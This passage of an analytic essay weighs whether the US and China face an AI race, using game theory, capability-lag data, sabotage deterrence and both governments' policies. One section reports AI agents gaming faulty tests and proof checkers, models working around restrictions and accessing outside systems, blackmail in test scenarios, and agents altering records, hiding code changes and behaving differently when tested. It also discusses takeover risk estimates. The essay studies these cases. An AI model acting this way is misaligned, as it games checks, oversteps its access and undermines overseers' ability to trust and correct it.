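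The essay correctly adds that this threshold does not depend on how bad it would be to lose the race, but a government that dreads losing needs much more trust in its rival. If a rival's victory were worth −100 instead of −10, a government facing a 10 per cent danger would have to be 98 per cent sure that its rival would hold back. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning from Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control. They compare this thinking to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red".

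Fear on one side is also not enough to prevent a race. Suppose one government puts the chance that a race ends in catastrophe at 5 per cent and the other puts it at 20 per cent. The first will race whatever its rival does. The second expects a payoff of −28 if it stays out and −20 if it joins, so it races too.

### The case for an international halt

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against dangerous uses of powerful technology, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it would be safe and controllable and the public strongly supported it. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, signed the statement. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, two of whom work with the institute, argue in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) that such a halt could serve each country's own interests, because an uncontrolled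 AI would threaten the country that developed it as well as that country's rivals.

In one model, a country that races and wins has a 15 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A country that pauses avoids that risk but is less likely to win. If two evenly matched countries know fairly well what building superintelligence would require, and the winner takes everything, a joint pause is stable if catastrophe is at least about 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Pausing while the rival races is worthwhile only if catastrophe is at least about nine times as bad. With twice as much uncertainty about the technology, these thresholds fall to about 0.8 and 2.2, because cutting corners is less likely to decide the race.

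A large lead makes the front-runner more willing to pause. Suppose it would win 95 per cent of the time if both countries chose the same policy. Its best choice is then to pause, whether or not its rival does, since it will probably win anyway and can do so safely. The country behind will still race unless catastrophe is nearly four times as bad as winning is good, because racing gives it its only real chance of winning.

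Pimpale, by contrast, thinks the leader has no incentive to sign a treaty that benefits only the country that is behind. They disagree largely because they expect a treaty to do different things. Roussel and colleagues assume that a pause preserves the lead and that somebody eventually wins. A permanent ban would make the lead worthless, so the leader would have to fear losing control more to accept a ban than to accept a pause.

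*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* quotes Aschenbrenner, who expects that governments alarmed enough about AI to want a treaty will also have realised how much power is at stake. A demonstration of very capable AI could increase both their fear of losing control of it and their fear of falling behind. It would encourage restraint only if it made the first fear outweigh the second.

### What AI systems have done so far

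The evidence that might persuade a government comes from systems much weaker than superintelligence. Some of them break rules to get a better score, a behaviour researchers call reward hacking. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave AI agents programming problems in which one of the tests used to check their code was faulty. The agents could report the fault but were not allowed to write code designed to pass the faulty test.

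Seven per cent of agents working alone broke the rule, compared with 33 per cent of agents in teams in the first round, before they had seen any of their teammates' work. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents received the same sentence, they cheated in 30 of 68 cases. Cheating also spread between agents. In one experiment, 94 per cent of agents shown a colleague's accepted cheat broke the rules, compared with 4 per cent of those shown only legitimate work, according to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026).

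Google DeepMind saw something similar when it gave 100 agents 71 mathematical conjectures to work on. The technology site tbreak reports that one agent found a flaw in the program that checked proofs, and within 27 minutes fake solutions to all the remaining problems had spread through a shared library. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, writes that 14 per cent of the agents cheated despite instructions not to, and a quarter reported the cheating.

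Other failures have affected real systems. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that some of its most powerful models had gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). In October the company's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* reported that its Claude models had taken unintended actions on real websites, some run by US government agencies, and that in most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

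Misunderstood instructions do not explain every case. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describes models that ignored instructions not to cheat while mentioning those instructions in their written reasoning. MIRI has long warned that superintelligence could cause human extinction.

Some prominent researchers think the danger is serious and near. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in November 2026 that there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. Hinton said at the same event that nobody knows how to keep superintelligence under control. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the risk of AI causing human extinction within a decade at over 10 per cent, though he judged current models to be low-risk.

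Hubinger's figure is above the 1-in-11 threshold in the worked example, but it is an estimate for the whole world, not for one government's project. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 AI researchers in which between 38 and 51 per cent, depending on the question, saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome. The rest, about half or more, thought the chance was lower. A government could therefore find respected experts on either side of the threshold.

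### Whether the failures are minor, fixable or irrelevant

One reply is that the failures are minor, since faking a mathematical proof is far less serious than overpowering an army. Vaid's results come from controlled programming exercises, and most of the experiments began with a planted violation. One model, Claude Opus 5.5, identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted cheat. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) found a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk that the company's models of summer 2025 would contribute to a catastrophe through their own misaligned actions.

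These are good reasons not to treat the incidents as attempted takeovers, but they do not remove the concern that training can produce systems that pursue a score instead of what their developers wanted. A small failure of that kind could become serious in a more powerful system with fewer people checking its work.

Developers have also fixed some failures. In earlier tests, Claude threatened to blackmail people in invented scenarios. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* states that Anthropic traced the threats to internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in its own survival, and reported that newer models no longer make them. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* describes research in which models that learned to cheat in training also became willing to sabotage work and help malicious users.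 Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, giving the models more varied safety training, and telling them during training that the cheating was acceptable, so that they did not learn to associate it with wider misconduct. The essay's title suggests that cheating does not always lead to such severe misbehaviour.

However, new failures have appeared as developers fixed old ones. In later case studies, Anthropic describes agents altering records, hiding a code change and mislabelling a transcript. Finding and correcting such faults works well as long as people can still correct them. Katzke and Futerman worry that a system's first serious failure might take away that ability, and that a race would leave little time to look for faults beforehand.

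Today's systems may also reveal little about superintelligence, which might work quite differently. If so, their behaviour, good or bad, would be weak evidence of whether superintelligence would be safe. Rendall and colleagues add that leading models can often tell when they are being tested and sometimes adapt their behaviour, so even a model that passes every test may behave differently in use. They also criticise James Fearon for seeming to dismiss the danger because nobody can conceive of superintelligence clearly. They point out that people could not have conceived of viruses before modern medicine, yet biological warfare turned out to be a real risk.

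### The comparison with biological weapons

In 1969 American officials could judge how dangerous biological weapons were to their user from known biology and their own trials. Critics could use the same evidence to check the government's claims, as Tucker later did with Nixon's warning of global epidemics.

Some of the scientists who built the first atomic bomb worried that a test might ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on earth, a danger closer to the one people fear from AI. The scientists calculated the probability, found that it was small and went ahead. Nobody can make a comparable calculation for superintelligence, because the system does not exist and experts disagree about which of today's failures are relevant.

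The danger to the user also mattered less in Nixon's 1969 decision to renounce biological weapons than it would in a decision about AI. Most of his advisers saw little use for the weapons even if they worked safely, whereas a controlled superintelligence would be enormously useful. For a government to hold back, its fear of losing control would have to outweigh that benefit, and in most versions of the worked example it would still depend on its rival's restraint.

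Abraham and colleagues cite the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of rivals holding back together because they recognised a shared danger. The example is weak because the Soviet Union cheated, and even the deaths at Sverdlovsk did not end its programme. A government could likewise treat a limited AI accident as a failure of procedure and carry on.

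## The argument that a lead in advanced AI would be cancelled

A government could believe that advanced AI is powerful, and trust its engineers to control it, but still decide that being ahead would bring it little, because its rival would cancel the lead before the government could use it to gain power over the rival. McNamara made much the same argument about missile defence.

A rival might catch up by building similar AI or copying the leader's. The leader might take so long to use its AI that the head start runs out. Or the rival might sabotage the leading project before it succeeds. A government could believe one of these without the others, and still might not conclude that it should hold back.

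### How far behind the followers are

Every model at the frontier of AI since 2023 has been American, according to Epoch AI. The best Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, with a range of four to fourteen months. The broadcaster DW says China was once up to five years behind.

Other estimates compare particular models or tasks. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April. NDTV reports on a UK AI Security Institute study of cyber tasks. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists results for models whose weights anyone can download. Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese.

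| Measured by | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, on CAISI's tests | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models since January 2026, general ability | 4 months on average |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models in October 2026, cyber tasks | 6–7 months |
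| AI Security Institute | Open-weight and closed models in 2026, cyber tasks | 4–7 months, down from 6–10 for most of 2025 |

The choice of tests explains much of the spread. On a well-known set of science questions, DeepSeek V4 scored 90 per cent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 per cent. They scored 44 and 78 per cent on a software test that CAISI had never published, and 32 and 71 per cent on difficult cyber challenges. Developers can prepare their models for familiar tests, deliberately or not. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, found that public tests understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two.

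Chinese accounts often give the gap as a percentage. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) puts it at about 3 per cent, the lowest on record. But a small difference in score can mean a large difference in ability. GPT-5.5 was 460 points ahead of DeepSeek V4 on CAISI's combined scale, where every 200 points triple the odds of solving a task. GPT-5.5 would therefore have about a 93 per cent chance of solving a task that DeepSeek V4 had an even chance of solving.

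The lag may be growing again. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) put Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, well below the leading American models. In November, Ahmed (2026) reported in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind. CAISI's estimate also covers only released models. If a company uses a stronger model internally to speed up its research, its true lead is longer.

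Any given level of AI ability quickly becomes cheap. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, work that costs $1 million today would cost about $77,000 in a year and $6,000 in two. Earlier estimates vary widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly falls of about 3-fold and 25-fold on two mathematics tests, and of 10-fold to 1,000-fold in a study of several performance levels. According to Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025*, the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card are at most about a year behind the most advanced models.

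A rival can therefore get today's best AI cheaply if it waits, but by then the leader will have something better. That lead matters more if the advantage comes from having better AI than the other side, and less if the danger comes from a fixed ability, such as being able to break into a certain kind of system, because the rival will soon have that ability too.

### Copying, theft and chips

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing power as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) examines whether companies at such a disadvantage can make up for it by using their computing power more efficiently.

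Followers could invent better methods, but the richer companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. Followers could also reproduce the leaders' methods, which sometimes takes only months. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2 within seven months of its release. But a follower still has to train its own model while the leader keeps advancing, and the leader can copy the follower's ideas too.

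Distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one, helps the follower more. Among smaller models trained on the outputs of DeepSeek's R1, one with 32 billion parameters scored 62 per cent on a science test and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 per cent, compared with 72 per cent for R1 itself. Epoch AI tentatively guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold gap in computing power severalfold but doesn't close it.

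NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) accuses six companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of extracting billions of tokens (fragments of text) from American models, probably with their government's knowledge. The three American security agencies call this extraction the core of the companies' strategy. They date DeepSeek's copying for its R1 and V3 models to between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of copied models includes GPT-5, which OpenAI did not release until August 2025.

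Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* that China's foreign ministry called the accusations of copying "groundless". An analyst told Osmonbekov that American restrictions had left Chinese laboratories short of chips, which led them to find a way to do one of the main calculations in a language model using much less computing power. Chinese companies could have both copied American models and made discoveries of their own. It matters which contributed more to their progress, because an American company can limit copying by watching its customers more closely or keeping its best models to itself, though it loses revenue by doing so, but it can't stop Chinese companies from making discoveries.

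Stealing a model's weights would close the gap faster than distillation. The thief would get the finished model at full quality, without waiting for a training run. The thief would still need enough chips to run it, and would have to steal again to get the next model.

Export controls on chips work in the other direction. Osmonbekov cites a White House figure that 74 per cent of the world's computing power is in the United States. Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has only 7 per cent of the estimated AI computing capacity of the largest American site, according to a summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Epoch AI wrote in April that the gap was unlikely to narrow much within two or three years. After that, it could depend on smuggling, renting computers abroad and how quickly China learns to make better chips. Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder and chief scientist, had said that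 the gap might be widening.

The controls have also encouraged Chinese companies to become more efficient, which helps them keep up. But efficient methods spread, and a company with more chips can use them on a larger scale. That company can also run more AI systems to do research, so its lead could grow even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

### Whether a short lead is a reason to wait

Suppose the follower is seven months behind and the leader would need three years to turn better AI into an overwhelming military advantage. For the last 29 of those 36 months, the follower would have AI at least as good as the leader had at the start. If the leader needed only three months, the follower would be too late. Two governments could therefore agree on the length of the lead but disagree about whether it was worth having.

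A lag of the same length would also matter more if AI progress sped up, as METR thinks it has at Anthropic.

A government that believes it could catch up has little to lose if only its rival has the technology, which seems to favour restraint. But China would lose the ability to catch up quickly if it gave up advanced AI. It is only months behind because its companies employ thousands of researchers, buy all the chips they can get and train new models constantly. Kissinger could reassure doubters in 1969 that the United States would keep a biological weapons plant in readiness, but an AI programme could be kept in readiness only by keeping most of it.

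A short lead may give the leader a reason to hurry. Epoch AI notes that companies cannot rely on a model of fixed ability for long, so they face pressure to keep improving their models. A government might also try to use its lead before losing it. Nixon and Kissinger went ahead with MIRVs despite warnings that the Soviet Union would match them.

Rivals who expect each other to catch up are therefore more likely to show restraint if they also think that a lead of a few months makes little difference. Each side would then lose little by pausing and have little to gain by breaking the agreement. If they think those months could be decisive, the same evidence of a close race would make both go faster.

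### Slow use

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, gives a historical reason to think that a lead of a few months makes little difference. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that countries rise by spreading new technologies through their whole economies, rather than by dominating new industries. The technologies that matter most, such as electricity and computing, are useful almost everywhere. Spreading them takes decades and depends on training many ordinary engineers as well as a few brilliant ones.

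Ding's examples include Germany, which led the world in chemicals in the late nineteenth century while the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and standardised production across many industries. A century later, Japan took the lead in consumer electronics and some kinds of computer chip, and many Americans expected it to overtake the United States. It did not, and Ding attributes this partly to the wider use of computing in the American economy.

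Suppose two countries each adopt a new kind of AI at a steady pace over five years, but one starts eight months later. The leader is never more than about 13 percentage points ahead in adoption. If adoption took only one year, the gap would reach 67 points. If the follower started eight months late but took four years while the leader took five, it would overtake the leader 40 months after the leader began.

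A follower could have such an advantage. An executive whose company measures how businesses use AI told Osmonbekov that Chinese models handled about 75 per cent of engineering tasks reasonably well at a fifth of the cost of American ones. If most firms need a cheap model more than the best one, the country with the second-best AI might benefit more than the leader. However, anyone can download many of these models, so American firms can benefit from them too.

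Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also expect people and organisations to set the pace, even though they call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. One of their examples is medicine, where AI may well speed up drug discovery but clinical trials still take years. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that adoption lags decades behind invention in fields where mistakes are dangerous.

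Kapoor and colleagues treat these delays as changeable. They ask whether drug testing could become faster and which institutions need reform. A government could also conclude that the delays can be shortened, and try to remove its own bottlenecks before its rivals remove theirs.

The argument is strongest for the economy as a whole and weakest for an AI company's own research. The company can use a new model to write code and run experiments without first persuading hospitals to adopt it or retraining a national workforce. A cyber operation may also need only a small team. The case for a decisive advantage relies mainly on these uses. Kapoor and colleagues reply that AI does far better on tasks with easily checked answers than on open-ended ones such as research. They plan to repeat their tests of AI research agents as models improve.

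Ding's history has a similar limit. He explains how countries became richer than their rivals over several decades, whereas supporters of the decisive-advantage argument fear a sudden change in military power. Even if his theory is right about electricity, it may not apply to advanced AI, which could help speed its own adoption by writing software for its users or training them.

Someone who accepts the argument has little reason to sacrifice safety for a few months' lead. In the example above, if full adoption took five years everywhere, delaying a new model by six months would put a country at most 10 percentage points behind. That supports a pause for testing or negotiating an agreement, but not giving up advanced AI, because the country that used it more widely would eventually be richer and stronger. Countries would still compete to use it in schools, factories and armed forces.

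### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI. They accept that superintelligence could let one state dominate the others, but argue that its rivals would not let it get that far. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) summarise it in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* as a form of deterrence in which rivals respond with preventive sabotage to any state's aggressive bid for AI dominance.

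The name "mutual assured AI malfunction" recalls mutual assured destruction, but sabotage would stop the leader from getting what it wanted rather than punish it afterwards. Sabotage is therefore closer to the offsets to missile defence that McNamara expected. Rivals would have reason to act because they could suffer whether the leader controlled its superintelligence or lost control of it.

The value of the prize affects how reliable the threat has to be. Suppose success is worth 10 to the leader, the project costs 2, and sabotage would do another 3 in damage. If *s* is the chance that sabotage stops the project, the attempt is worth:

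10(1 − *s*) − 3*s* − 2

This is positive when *s* is below about 62 per cent. If success is worth 100, the attempt is worthwhile unless sabotage has at least a 95 per cent chance of working. For sabotage to work, the rival has to notice the project in time, decide to act and succeed. If each step has an 80 per cent chance, given the ones before, *s* is only 51 per cent, too low to deter the leader in either case.

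Detection is the first difficulty. Large data centres are hard to hide, and even a private group, Epoch AI, estimated the capacity of the one in Horinger. But a better training method may not require a new building. Fujimoto and Benz add that nuclear inspectors could measure something physical, such as the neutrons that distinguished one Soviet missile from another that looked identical. They know of no comparable way to detect the harm an AI system could do before it happens.

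Hendrycks and his co-authors expect spies to supply much of the missing information, which is plausible while AI companies have weak security. But the authors also want companies to protect model weights from theft by terrorists and other dangerous groups. Security strong enough to prevent this would also make it harder for a rival government to see what the companies were doing.

Even a well-informed rival might not know when to act, because no single event marks the start of a bid for dominance. A company training its next commercial product and a state seeking superintelligence would use much the same chips and methods. DeepSeek and CAISI differed by six months in their estimates of how far behind DeepSeek V4 was, although anyone could download the model. Governments would know much less about a secret model. The paper proposes that states make clear which projects they would tolerate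 and how they would respond to the others. This would reduce the risk of misunderstanding, but the two sides would still need a way to tell which kind of project they were looking at.

A state could also protect itself by spreading its computing across many sites and keeping copies of its models. Sabotage might then delay the project without ending it. The argument depends on advanced AI projects being much easier to disrupt than to defend. The size of today's largest data centres supports this, but fear of sabotage would give governments a reason to stop concentrating their computing power.

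The most serious objection is that sabotage could start a war. Rendall and colleagues doubted that leaders would readily attack a nuclear power over research that looked harmless. If the leading state shares that doubt, the threat of sabotage will not deter it. Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of responses that begins with espionage and covert interference, to give a state choices short of open attack. They also recommend building data centres away from cities to limit deaths in an attack. These measures could make escalation less likely or less deadly. But the victim might not believe that a limited attack would stay limited, and a state that expected sabotage might strike first.

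"Superintelligence Strategy" said in 2025 that mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) already described the position of the leading AI powers. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing has since kept growing about fourfold a year, so fear of sabotage has evidently not held the company back. One possible reply is that no project has yet come close enough to dominance for a rival to act.

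MAIM would penalise the attempt to gain a lead, so it is a more promising source of restraint than catching up or slow use. A credible ability to stop a cheater could also help to sustain an agreement, much as inspection did in Antarctica, because a state would lose less if only its rival had the technology. Without an agreement, a government might prefer to hide its project, spread it out and finish it before anyone could interfere.

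MAIM also depends on rivals rejecting the other two arguments. A government that expected to catch up in seven months, or that thought a lead would take decades to matter, would have little reason to risk war by attacking a data centre. The threat of sabotage is therefore credible only if rivals believe the leader is about to gain a lasting advantage, and that belief also makes winning the race attractive.

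### Why there is no exchange rate for AI

McNamara's analysts could estimate how much the Soviet Union would have to spend to offset each dollar the United States spent on missile defence. Their assumptions were debatable, but both sides of the argument in Washington could see them.

Someone could attempt a similar calculation for AI. If a company with a tenth of the leader's budget reproduced each of the leader's models eight months later, it would offset each dollar the leader spent with ten cents of its own. But the company would also be at a disadvantage during those eight months, and nobody knows how large that disadvantage would be. It would be almost nothing if AI takes decades to change the balance of power, and enormous if the leader could disarm its rival in that time. Delay mattered less in missile defence, because the Soviet Union needed its extra missiles only before a war began,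 and nobody expected finishing Nike-X eight months earlier to decide the Cold War.

Sabotage is just as hard to assess, because its main drawback would be the risk of war, which depends on how the victim reacts. In money alone, it might cost far less than the data centre it disabled, which would look excellent by McNamara's standard.

Missile defence was also easier to give up because it had only one use. Once officials believed that the Soviet Union would offset Nike-X, they had little other reason to build it. A government certain that its rival would match every advance in AI would still want AI for its hospitals, factories and scientists.

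## What the American and Chinese governments appear to believe about AI, and what could change their minds

Neither the American nor the Chinese government has publicly accepted that a lead in advanced AI would be worth little. President Trump says it would be worth almost everything. Xi Jinping talks more about keeping AI under human control, while his government tries to make China less dependent on American technology. But both governments also do things that would be strange if they were certain that a few months' lead would decide who dominates the world.

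### What Washington says a lead is worth

*Winning the Race*, the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set global standards and gain broad economic and military benefits. It did not claim that the winner could impose its will on every rival.

Superville and Tang (2026), in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, report that when a journalist asked Trump in September whether the industry should slow down, he replied that "whoever wins AI wins" and suggested that winning would help to deal with the technology's risks. On that view, the danger of AI is another reason to be ahead. Two weeks later, just after meeting Xi in Washington, he rejected combining American and Chinese AI efforts. "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," he said, according to Al Jazeera's *Trump rejects combining US-China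 AI efforts* (2026). He compared warnings about AI to what he called "hoaxes", such as climate change.

His officials are less sure of the lead. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology director, told senators in September 2025 that the United States had been comfortably ahead in 2020 but that the gap had begun to close significantly by 2024. His remedy, according to The Star's *White House adviser calls for US to defend its AI lead* (2025), was to export American chips, algorithms and applications together so that other countries would build on them. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) reports that he rejected global governance of AI at a summit in India in February 2026. Kratsios was describing a competition for customers, in which a lead is valuable but a rival can narrow it.

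The administration's main response to safety worries is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American companies signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a voluntary one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent boards. Trump called it morally binding. Reuters reported in December that the companies had until the end of the year to form safety teams and hire auditors. These terms do not require the companies to slow down. On the morning of the signing, Trump said that governing AI jointly with Xi would hurt American companies (KSL, *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies*).

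The administration uses "super intelligence", the term in the accord's title, to mean all AI. So when American officials announce an agreement with China on super intelligence, they may be talking about ordinary chatbots or military software rather than AI far more capable than any human.

American export controls fit the belief that China would gain a great deal from better AI. On 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi again, the Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those that Chinese companies rent in foreign data centres. Yet the United States still licenses sales to China of the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, defended this policy by saying that Chinese buyers had ordered few H200s and that China was probably many years behind in making its own chips (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military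 AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

A government convinced that a lead of a few months would be decisive would be unlikely to sell its rival chips that could shorten that lead. Washington may think the lead is valuable but not decisive, or that selling older chips keeps China dependent on American suppliers. It may also have no single view. Bessent had to play down his differences with the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, over the restrictions.

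### Whether China is racing

China's State Council published its "AI Plus" plan in August 2025. The council wants AI agents and AI-equipped devices in use across more than 70 per cent of the relevant parts of the economy and society by 2027, and more than 90 per cent by 2030. The plan covers science, industry, consumer goods, public services, government and international cooperation. A country can achieve such widespread use with the second-best models.

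A plan for international AI governance that China had issued a month earlier has a similar emphasis. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who read it in translation, found almost nothing in it but general references to capabilities, adoption and infrastructure, as he wrote in *The Week in AI Governance*. Eric Schmidt, who co-wrote "Superintelligence Strategy", also doubts that China is racing. In August 2025, he and the analyst Selina Xu wrote in *The New York Times* that China cared far less about surpassing human intelligence than about using the AI it already had.

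The low demand for H200s is some evidence for this view, since a state in a desperate race would presumably buy every chip it could. But Bessent attributed the lack of orders to China's wish to develop its own chips, and a government might accept slower progress now to avoid depending on its rival later.

There is also evidence that China wants to lead. In 2017 the State Council set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. In spring 2026 Beijing ordered the American company Meta to undo its completed $2 billion takeover of Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents. Bloomberg's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026) treats the order as a sign that Beijing wants home-grown AI. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, argues in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that Beijing will not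 negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and that only maximum pressure through export controls can change its calculations.

The two sides of this dispute are partly answering different questions, because China could want to lead the world in AI without expecting any particular system to be decisive. It would also need good models if its aim were wide adoption. Chinese officials may be hiding a more ambitious programme, as Soviet officials hid their biological weapons programme after 1972, though a very large one would be hard to conceal because it would need so many chips. The public evidence supports the claim that China is trying to catch up with the United States and depend less on it, but does not show that Chinese leaders have organised a national effort to build superintelligence first.

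China's draft export controls of 16 October 2026 also suggest that Chinese officials do not think their best AI models could decide a contest with the United States. The commerce ministry proposed restricting 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, companies must register exports of these technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. Beijing evidently sees some value in keeping Chinese AI from foreigners. But the draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and it lets foreigners use restricted models through websites and apps. If officials thought their best models could be decisive, they would have good reason to stop companies from giving them away. The exemption is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because the published models are months behind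 the American frontier, so China gives up less by sharing them.

### What the two governments have agreed

American and Chinese leaders have discussed AI regularly since 2023:

| Meeting | Outcome | Left unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, November 2023 | Agreement to start government talks on AI | What the talks were for |
| Geneva, May 2024 | First round of talks | Any joint measure |
| Lima, November 2024 | Agreement that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons | Other military uses |
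| Beijing, May 2026 | Agreement on a new dialogue, announced by China | When it would start |
| Washington, September 2026 | A "super intelligence" dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents | What counts as an incident |
| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Humans to be involved in major military decisions, according to Bessent | How either side would check |

The Geneva talks failed partly because the two governments sent different kinds of people. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), an American think tank, reports that the United States brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy specialists who wanted export controls lifted. After the Beijing summit, China's foreign ministry announced that the two governments would hold a dialogue, but Washington did not immediately announce the same (CSIS, *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China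 Tech Competition*).

The later accounts differ too. Bessent called the agreement on military decisions one of the main achievements of Trump's trip to Asia. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the Chinese state news agency's report of the same meeting, does not mention the agreement. In it, Xi calls on both countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI "always" under human control.

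Even if both governments keep the promise, that will be little evidence of how much they value a lead in AI. An army can put a person in charge of every attack and still want far better AI than its enemy has. Bessent made this point when he said the agreement had nothing to do with competition. He described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, which is a claim about what a country loses when only its rival has the technology.

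The incident channel could be more useful because it could give each side evidence about danger, but it remains vague. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, found it unclear which incidents would qualify. In mid-November, EconoTimes could not find out who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

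### Companies with beliefs of their own

Some company leaders are more worried than the American government. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow down so that safety measures could catch up. Superville and Tang report that Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly agreed. All three run companies that compete to build the best models, yet they seem to prefer joint restraint to joint pursuit. Players have that preference in both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, and the three leaders' statements don't show whether any of them would also give up the chance to be alone in front.

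Amodei's later actions are better evidence. On 30 November, he announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed the first and largest stage of training its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment (making AI do what its developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the delay. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

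Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about one day for every two or three weeks of delay. This small effect is plausible because Anthropic's smaller-scale research continues and its competitors do not have to wait. The delay may still be worthwhile if the company uses it to fix a serious weakness. It also shows that a leading company can hold back without waiting for its rivals, at least briefly. But Anthropic has not given up its next model, so the delay is a much smaller step than Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons.

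Chinese companies can also have more ambitious goals for AI than the adoption targets in their government's "AI Plus" policy. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that his company's goal was AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. In September 2025 Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, described superintelligence as the eventual aim. The Chinese government may not share these goals, but influential scientists and executives can change a government's mind, as Yuri Ovchinnikov helped to do in Moscow.

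### What could persuade them

American officials gave up biological weapons after a review that drew on decades of research and field trials. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an experiment on loss of control that laboratories in both countries could repeat. This is already possible with current models whose weights are published, since anyone with enough computers can run them, and American and Chinese researchers can check each other's findings. The United Nations has also set up a scientific panel on AI, whose first report informed a meeting of all 193 member states in Geneva in the summer of 2026, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026).

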